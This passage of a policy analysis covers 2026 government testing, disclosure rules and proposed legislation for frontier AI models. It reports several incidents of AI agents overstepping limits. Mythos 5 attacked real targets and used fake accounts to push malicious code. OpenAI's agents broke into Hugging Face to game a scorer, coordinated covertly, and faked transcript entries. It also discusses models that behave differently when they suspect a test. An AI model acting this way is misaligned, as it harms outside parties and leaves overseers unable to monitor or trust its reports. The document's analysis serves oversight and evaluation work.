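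Spending should be more revealing. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026), based on payments with the company's business cards, put Anthropic's share of AI spending at 47.6 per cent in June and 67.9 per cent in July. OpenAI's share fell from 49.9 to 30.0 per cent. Total spending in the sample more than doubled between the two months, so spending on Anthropic roughly tripled and spending on OpenAI rose by about a quarter, based on multiplying the shares by Slash's spending index. Customers may have come back to Anthropic when Fable 5 returned after its withdrawal, but overall they did not spend less with OpenAI. Slash warns that a few large bills can move its figures, and it gives no split for May, so June can't be compared with a normal month.

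Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the withdrawal, and then recovered, according to Hammond's (2026) Financial Times article *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. The company's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. OpenAI also recovered quickly from its delay. By late August its annualised revenue had grown by 35 per cent since the start of July, helped by GPT-5.6.

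Fable 5 sold less well than expected after its return. In its first month back, it accounted for 11.4 per cent of business spending on Anthropic's models, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 23 per cent of spending on OpenAI's. Ramp attributes the weak sales to Fable 5's price, which was about twice Sol's. Analysts and investors who spoke to Hammond also gave more weight to price and the adequacy of older models than to political uncertainty.

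Hammond reports that Ramp's economist gave another cause, data-retention rules that the Trump administration imposed. But in its 12 June statement, Anthropic described keeping customer data for 30 days as its own policy, adopted to detect misuse. The stricter filter may also have put off some programmers. With so many possible causes, Fable 5's weak sales are a poor measure of the withdrawal's lasting effect.

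### Measuring a lasting effect

The three cases show that the US government can take a leading model off the world market in one evening, without publishing its evidence, and that a developer may then restrict its next model on request. Officials used this power briefly and backed down once the companies had made changes or passed tests. All this happened within a month, under one administration that was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Models that passed review without trouble would leave no public trace, so review may delay releases less often than the known cases suggest.

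Market shares over the following months can't show the effect of the restrictions, because too much else changed. GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 came out within four weeks of the order, and Anthropic released the cheaper Opus 5 in late July. A better test would compare businesses that started using Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June with similar ones that didn't, tracking how much each group spent with every developer over the next year. Even then, the effect could be small simply because the first group had the model for only three days and may not have had time to depend on it.

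The order named foreign nationals, so a company in Germany or India has more reason than an American one to fear a repeat. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst quoted by Fortune (2026), thought such customers might gradually move to suppliers in their own countries. If he is right, foreign businesses should have added non-American models faster than American businesses did after June, especially when renewing long contracts. Anthropic and the cloud companies have records that would show whether this happened. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the government could impose similar restrictions again and that they could damage its reputation whatever the outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

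To study how early access affects customers' own markets, researchers would need the names of the organisations the government approved and those it turned down. They could then check whether approved security companies won more contracts than similar companies that were turned down. To study the effect on developers, they would need a record of when each one submitted a model, when the government cleared it and what changes officials asked for. If small developers waited 30 days and large ones five, for example, that would support the critics' argument. The administration holds these records, and in October it withheld the messages that name the trusted partners.

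## Studies of what outsiders can check

Anyone with an account can ask a released model for attack code and count how often it refuses. A tester needs a version with reduced safeguards to find out whether the model could have written the code, and the developer's training records to learn where the skill came from. The tester's access therefore limits what a test can establish, and for most of CAISI's evaluations neither the access nor the result is public.

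### Levels of access

| Access | What the tester gets | What it can show | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public use | The same product as any customer | Whether the product refuses dangerous requests, and whether known tricks get past the refusals | What the model can do without its safeguards |
| Reduced safeguards | A version that refuses less | How capable the model is | Whether a low score reflects inability or a lack of effort |
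| The model's reasoning | The text a model writes for itself while it works | Whether the model failed, refused or suspected a test | Anything the model works out without writing it down |
| Internals and training records | Parameters, signals inside the network, training data, code and logs | Whether further training brings out a hidden skill, and whether the model had already seen the test questions | Whatever nobody yet knows how to read from the internals |

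Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors learn too little about a system from using it alone. With what they call "black-box access", auditors can only send a system inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets them examine the model's parameters and internal signals and train it further. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, source code and the developer's own test results. As far as was publicly known in early 2024, outside audits of the leading closed models had relied mainly on black-box access.

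Black-box testers cannot try every input. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain five-word phrase. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰ possible phrases, so a tester who guesses will almost certainly miss the right one. With white-box access, the tester can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards bad behaviour. This makes the search much more efficient, though it may still fail.

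Testers with only black-box access also can't tell which part of a product causes its behavior. When a chatbot refuses a request, the refusal may come from a separate filter rather than the model, in which case the refusals stop if someone gets around the filter. Testers who can train the model further can look for skills it doesn't normally show. If a little training on hacking raises a low hacking score to a high one, the original score understated the model's ability.

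*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum because it provides direct evidence of how a particular system behaves, works for any type of model and carries less risk than deeper access. A tester who had all the training records but couldn't query the model would have to guess how it behaves. Black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient, so this position is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument.

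*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains why minimum access is not enough for testing dangerous abilities. Safeguards and usage limits both interfere with testing, and usage limits can keep the sample too small for a reliable result. Reading the model's reasoning helps a tester distinguish a refusal or a weak effort from real inability.

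An incident during UK AISI's testing in July 2026 shows how conclusions can change with access. The institute asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its hacking safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It also used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

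When Mythos 5 attacked its targets, it often concluded in its reasoning that they were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this excuse in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* by recreating the situation in a simulation, and found that the model's justifications were invalid. It often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. A record of the model's actions would show only the attack, and a tester who had read the reasoning but not rerun the test might have called the attack an honest mistake.

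### Why a score needs its method

Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks. A different 100 tasks of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score. For a score *p* on *n* tasks, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

A model that solves 40 of 100 tasks has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 50 per cent. A rival that scores 48 per cent has a similar margin, and the margin on the difference between the two is nearly 14 points, so the rival's 8-point lead could easily be luck. Reducing the margin on the difference to 8 points would take about 300 tasks.

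Task-by-task results can reveal more than the totals. Suppose the rival solved the same 40 tasks as the first model and 8 others. If the two models were equally good, the chance that all eight differences would favour the same model would be less than 1 per cent. If the rival instead solved 28 tasks that the first model failed, and failed 20 that the first model solved, the totals would still be 40 and 48, but the 28 to 20 split would be very weak evidence that the rival is better.

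Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. A model with a 10 per cent chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has a 65 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Two honest testers could therefore report 10 per cent and 65 per cent for the same model. A reader who gets only a verdict, such as "model B is the better hacker", can't tell whether it reflects skill, luck or extra attempts.

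Readers also need to know when a test has changed, because they could otherwise mistake the effect of the new test for a change in the models. CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking found that its answers to questions in Chinese agreed with about 26 per cent of Chinese Communist Party talking points. NIST warned against comparing this result directly with CAISI's earlier DeepSeek report, because CAISI had since expanded the set of questions.

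### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro gives outsiders enough detail to check part of the result. It compared the open-weight model with three American models on nine benchmarks (CAISI, 2026). The combined score comes from a method developed for exams, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report uses the same type of score.

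| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench | Software | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | No score | 46% |
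| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Combined score, with 95% margin | All | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek had reported results on par with those of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

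Most of the disagreement comes from three of the nine benchmarks in the table, CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, where V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points. On the other six, V4 Pro is within five points of Opus 4.6, and on four of those it is ahead. CAISI gives each field equal weight and divides that weight equally among the field's benchmarks, so the three where V4 Pro trails carry half the total weight on this list.

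They are also the hardest for outsiders to repeat. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are not public. CAISI built CTF-Archive-Diamond from 285 challenges on an Arizona State University platform, so anyone repeating that test would need to know which ones CAISI chose.

Outsiders can check much of the rest. Anyone with enough chips can run V4 Pro, and CAISI disclosed its hardware, model settings, agent software and limits on token use. It checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond. But outsiders may get different scores on public tests. CAISI acknowledged that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, software and token limits.

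V4 Pro's weak results on the less public tests have two plausible explanations. DeepSeek may have trained the model on public questions or others very like them, which would inflate its scores on public benchmarks. Or CAISI's tests and setup may suit the American models better. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it didn't pick them because V4 Pro did badly on them. Its choice of subjects could still favour American models, though, and outsiders can't settle the question without the hidden tasks.

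The eight-month figure has other weaknesses. CAISI measured hacking and abstract reasoning with a single benchmark each, and it estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only part of the test. The 28-point margin of error doesn't account for the choice of benchmarks, which could matter much more, as DeepSeek's own results suggest. OpenAI developed one of the benchmarks, FrontierScience, and its GPT-5.5 scored highest on it. In May CAISI promised a description of PortBench and a fuller account of its methods.

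CAISI's cost comparisons have favoured both American models and DeepSeek, though a sceptic could also point to the politics around its work. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said it was clear that "American AI dominates", according to NIST. In that evaluation, GPT-5 mini cost 35 per cent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for the same performance, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). In 2026, CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared costs.

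### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI then gave privileged access to METR, a third-party evaluator. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much outsiders can learn from such access and how much the developer can still withhold.

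Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had improvised. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It published its report on 26 August, four weeks after agreeing terms with OpenAI and about six weeks after the attack ended.

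METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that could not be solved as instructed. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs present such tasks. These agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. An investigator who had only a record of their actions might have concluded that they were trying to steal the answers.

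Even the record of actions wasn't fully reliable, because about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. METR found only small, obvious tests of this trick but couldn't rule out subtler ones.

METR expanded its report and revised its findings after OpenAI gave it more transcripts. On the first two visits it worked with about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. METR pointed out that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI provided a second set of 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR could check how complete the data was only because it had both the messages and the transcripts. It picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcripts they came from, and concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95 per cent of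 the board's activity.

METR could not question the internal research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used that model. The agreed scope left out similar behaviour during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat. METR could therefore describe what the agents did and how they reasoned, but not how training had produced the behaviour or whether the fixes would work. METR acknowledges in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that investigating root causes could take weeks or months.

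The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. The same model had powered about 5 per cent of the attacking agents. It made mistakes and often uncritically accepted the agents' own view of events, and METR couldn't rule out that it lied.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than 100. METR attached a statement that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it. METR also disclosed that its worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators had influenced some of its decisions during drafting, but it stood by its conclusions.

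A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have full editorial independence and the kind of access that American air-crash investigators get. That would address the limited scope and the redactions, but it would probably require a law. Even under OpenAI's terms, readers know what METR saw, what it didn't see and who could edit the report, none of which they know for most of CAISI's tests of American models.

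### Models that suspect a test

A test result is a poor guide to ordinary use if the model behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it. In December 2026 UK AISI published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a study of how easily people can monitor AI agents. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In the study, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) warned that many of the properties that let people monitor agents were weakening, some faster than expected.

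A model that considers whether it is being tested may not be convinced that it is, and even a suspicious model may behave as it otherwise would. But suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of runs when it suspects a test and in 20 per cent when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 96 per cent of test runs, the tester will see misbehaviour in about 2.7 per cent. If only 10 per cent of customers' tasks make it suspicious, the rate in real use will be about 18 per cent. The tester could compare suspicious and unsuspicious runs to see whether suspicion changes the model's behaviour, but only about four runs in every hundred would be unsuspicious.

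*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) measures how often a model brings up being tested without being prompted and, separately, how well it can tell tests from real use when asked. Some suspicion may be unavoidable, since a high-stakes task that models rarely get in real use is itself a clue that they are being tested.

Anthropic can also examine the model's internal workings. In 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, it found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected a choice the model made. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for not estimating whether this suspicion makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

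The figures of 96 and 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2 are compatible because they come from different tests and use different definitions. UK AISI counted every run in which the model considered the possibility, while Anthropic counted only those in which suspicion seemed to affect a choice. Without the definitions, a reader might think one of the testers had made a mistake.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a third-party evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. The public learned of this because the developer disclosed it. A government that tests models behind closed doors could also find that it can't judge a model's alignment, and still announce that it had tested the model.

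The July incident is also harder to interpret because models may suspect they are being tested. UK AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum. The improvement could come from better training, which would make the newer models safer, or from recognising the test, in which case they may only look safer. Both organisations published their investigations, so other researchers can examine the evidence and design a test to settle the question. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks its surroundings are simulated.

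### What developers disclose

Researchers without special access depend largely on what developers publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. The average score was 37 out of 100 in October 2023, when the index covered ten companies, according to Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues. It rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

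The fall doesn't prove that companies published less. The 2025 edition added indicators, made several others stricter and included four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) among its 13 companies, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Low scores for newcomers would lower the average even if every other company had disclosed as much as before. But newcomers can't explain falls at individual companies, such as Meta's drop from 60 to 31, reported in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Scoring the 2024 disclosures by the 2025 criteria would show how much of such a drop comes from the stricter rules.

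The companies disclosed least about training data, training compute and what happens after release. Without the training data, an outsider can't easily tell whether a model was trained on a test's questions. That gap would matter less if government testers, who may have better access, published more of what they find.

### Publishing methods without spoiling the tests

Publishing test tasks can put them in a model's training data or teach people to do harm. But a tester can keep the tasks secret and still publish how many there were, how many attempts the model got, which tools it had, whether its safeguards were on and how large the margin of error was. These details wouldn't reveal any answers and would be of little use to a criminal.

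A tester can also publish a random sample of its tasks. Suppose it releases 100 of its 500 tasks and keeps the other 400 hidden. If a later model scores 80 per cent on the public tasks and 50 per cent on the hidden ones, it was probably trained on the public tasks or very similar ones. Luck is a very unlikely explanation, because the 30-point gap has a margin of error of only about 9 points.

When test questions are sensitive only for a while, a tester could release them after replacing them with new ones. If the tester had posted a digital fingerprint of the questions on the day of the test, anyone could confirm that they hadn't changed. Anthropic posted such fingerprints for unfixed flaws.

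Summaries are safer still but less useful, because a government can use pooled trends to see how fast hacking skill is improving, but not to compare two particular models. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. In June 2026, UK AISI announced that it had begun to release some of the software behind its evaluations, so other testers can use the same tools with their own questions.

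Some biology and hacking tests may be too dangerous to describe in any detail. For sensitive audits, Casper and colleagues suggest letting outside researchers run any analysis through a system that prevents them from copying the model's parameters, or having them work in a secure facility under legal restrictions. A government could use the same arrangement for a classified test. A second team with security clearance could rerun the test and publish one sentence saying whether it got the same result.

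## Legal comparison: who must disclose what about model tests

The EU and California require developers of the largest AI models to disclose some of what their safety tests find, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. None of the three requires a government to publish the results of its own tests. Congress has passed no comparable law, so the only federal arrangements are the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 and a nonbinding accord between developers and the White House.

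| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations, with the heaviest duties only for those above $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same as California |
| Who tests | The developer, usually with outside evaluators; the European Commission can also run tests | The developer, which decides whether to involve outsiders | The developer |
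| Who receives the results | The AI Office, part of the Commission | The state's emergency services office gets incident reports and some risk summaries | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
| What the public sees | A summary, in some cases | A safety framework, and a summary of the risk assessment for each new model | Much the same as California |

### The EU's rules

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must evaluate the model, try to defeat its safeguards, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents to the AI Office. These rules also cover open-weight models above the threshold.

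A code of practice published in July 2025 details how companies can comply with the Act. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, must show in some other way that it complies. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each new model, normally before release, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. The report includes test results, any findings by outside evaluators and a few randomly chosen examples of what the model did in each test. Officials can use these examples to check whether a low score came from inability, a refusal or a badly designed task.

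Signatories must also have independent evaluators test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process or they searched properly and found no qualified evaluators.

The public gets much less information than the AI Office. A signatory must publish a summary of its report only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can leave out trade secrets and details that would weaken its safeguards. The AI Office may therefore hold detailed test results for American models on which CAISI has published nothing.

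Under the Act, the Commission could begin enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through appointed experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can challenge these decisions in EU courts, whereas Executive Order 14409 provides no appeal. Britain has no equivalent law, and UK AISI publishes its results by choice.

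### California and New York

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, relies more on publication. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses. A developer that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must also summarise its risk assessment and say how far third-party evaluators took part, though the law doesn't require it to use any.

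Developers can redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The White House similarly listed the records about the review framework that it was withholding, but only after Protect Democracy sued.

Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. This is one of the few legal duties that cover unreleased models. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office, normally within 15 days, and these reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

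The state laws define an incident narrowly. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that they generally require actual harm, such as death or injury, though they also cover models that deceive their developers to escape controls. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

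New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's is $1 million per violation. Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter revenue rate, so bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

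CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in the United States and abroad, on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. California may go further. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (September 2026) discusses state AI safety bills covering audits, which would add to SB 53 if enacted.

### Whether developers have complied

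Comparing laws shows what developers must disclose. Compliance is harder to verify because much of the required information goes only to regulators. An outsider can't check whether a model report reached the AI Office on time or included the required examples.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview and OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 contain much of what California's SB 53 requires. But both companies were publishing system cards before SB 53 existed, so the cards don't show that the law changed their behaviour.

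In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI denied it. The group could make a specific accusation because the law required OpenAI to publish its framework. The federal framework is unpublished, so nobody outside the US government's review process can make a similar complaint about it.

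More evidence should be available in 2027, when California's emergency services office must start publishing yearly summaries of incident reports, without naming the developers. New York's law will have only just taken effect.

### The White House accord and its audit deadline

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Trump administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force). One of its vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, who kept the 2023 merger guidelines in force as FTC chairman. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the administration in September. The accord had four commitments but no dates until the task force and the companies met on 3 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

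| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up an in-house safety team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to have independent board members review compliance |

The companies have to hire an auditor by 31 December, but Stan notes that they have no deadline for finishing the audit. A company could sign a contract that day, receive its first findings a year later and still have met the hiring deadline.

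None of these commitments requires a company to publish its audit. The White House statement, quoted by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes the auditor's job only as "to monitor model safety". The planned controls are somewhat more specific, since they are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. But the companies haven't committed to a common audit standard or a minimum level of access for auditors, and METR's work at OpenAI showed how much an investigator's findings depend on access.

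The accord is also nonbinding, as Semafor describes it in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A company that misses a deadline would risk embarrassment and the administration's displeasure, but not a fine.

Some findings could still become public through California's SB 53. If a large developer uses the auditor's work in its risk assessment for a new model, the law requires it to publish a summary of the assessment and describe the role of outside evaluators. However, the developer would write that summary and could keep the auditor's full report private.

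### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
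| Sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Representative Lori Trahan |
| Who would test | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Who could block a release | The government, which would have to approve each advanced model | The commerce secretary | The government |
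| Binding safety standards | Approval required before release | Yes, set by the government | No |

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, though it is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. FRONTIER began as a bipartisan bill in July, but its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the revised version.

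The MONITOR Act would require developers to get permission before releasing a model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A law would at least make the requirement public. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models earlier, before a company used them internally, so they could see the unreleased models that public measurements miss.

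Private testers depend on the developers they test for business. An earlier House draft, from June, would have required large developers to hire a licensed verification organisation to audit their compliance with transparency rules, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Such an audit could show that a developer had broken its own safety policy, but not that the policy was too weak.

Government testers don't need the developers' business, but they do need money and protection from political pressure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry. It also warns that a testing requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced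 by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee approved a bill authorising $20 million a year for the centre, twice its 2026 funding. That would be $4 million for each of the five developers if CAISI spent nothing on testing Chinese models. Obernolte called the sum insufficient and proposed an amendment to authorise $100 million, but withdrew it.

Evaluators' independence may be harder to secure than their funding. CAISI reports informally to the White House, so government evaluators could face pressure over which companies' models to pass.

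Senator Maria Cantwell's proposed principles would use both government and outside testers. An aide suggested that government experts could test whether models can help with biological or nuclear weapons, while outside groups could test whether AI agents deceive their operators, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). This division makes sense because only the weapons tests need much secret knowledge, so the results of the deception tests would be easier to publish. Cantwell would also require developers to disclose risks and the steps they take to reduce them.

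The sponsors have been less specific about what the public would see than about blocking powers. The SAFE AI Act outline was announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), which promises "increased transparency" from developers and mandatory incident reporting but leaves open whether the government evaluators would publish their own findings. In September, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, backed independent monitors who would report risks and "ensure transparency", but reporting to a regulator is very different from reporting to the public. The sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act also promised transparency and independent assessments from developers that spend heavily on research.

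**How a developer could challenge a decision.** The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise "due process" but don't say in their announcement who would hear an appeal or how quickly. Even without a special appeal process, a company can usually challenge a federal agency's final decision in American courts, though export-control decisions are exempt from most of that review. A formal order under any of these bills would therefore probably be easier to contest than the one that took Fable 5 offline in June, unless Congress limited the courts' role. But a court may take months, and a leading model can lose half its share of revenue within 12 weeks, so a slow appeal would be of little use to a developer.

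The SAFE AI Act's timetable is a further problem because it would let the government block models before the regular standards and tests existed. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which is a recent change. The June draft could have overridden several of them, including three on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July version of FRONTIER would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Under the current proposals, a developer might have to meet separate federal, California and New York requirements.

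### How size thresholds work

Lawmakers use thresholds to put duties on the largest developers and spare small ones. They use compute thresholds to identify powerful models and revenue thresholds to identify companies that can afford compliance staff.

Reaching the compute thresholds is expensive. If an Nvidia H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10²⁶ calculations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. A run at the EU's threshold would cost about $14 million. A university laboratory or a start-up adapting someone else's model is unlikely to reach either threshold.

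But a capable model can stay below both. The usual estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters a model uses for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is a third of the EU's threshold and about a thirtieth of the American one, for a model that outperformed GPT-4. The Commission can still designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk. SB 53 grants no such power, so California would have to change the law or its definitions to cover one.

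A revenue threshold has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a well-funded newcomer that reaches the frontier before it has many sales. xAI reached the frontier in only 17 months. The July version of FRONTIER addressed this by basing its upper tiers on how much a developer and its affiliates had spent on AI development over the previous 36 months, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). That rule would count a rich developer with no customers as large, while California would treat it as small.

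### Whether compliance costs deter new developers

Critics of regulation argue that even modest duties favour incumbents because much of the cost of complying, like that of government review, doesn't depend on a company's size. Large developers' enthusiasm for regulation adds to their suspicion. IAPP cites a report that OpenAI emailed congressional offices on 9 September, urging them to pass AI safety legislation. OpenAI may want to burden rivals, but it may also be worried about the technology or want one predictable set of rules.

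Research on the EU's data-protection law shows that regulation can increase market concentration. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that websites used about 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers just after the law took effect in 2018. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by about 17 per cent. However, the law applied to companies of every size, and websites may have dropped small suppliers because they trusted them less to comply. A law that exempts small developers should increase concentration less.

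In Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, the sponsors of the original bill argue that its spending tiers would let smaller innovators spend their time building technology instead of dealing with red tape. This is a prediction, and there is little direct evidence yet on what frontier rules cost or whether they have kept anyone out of the market.

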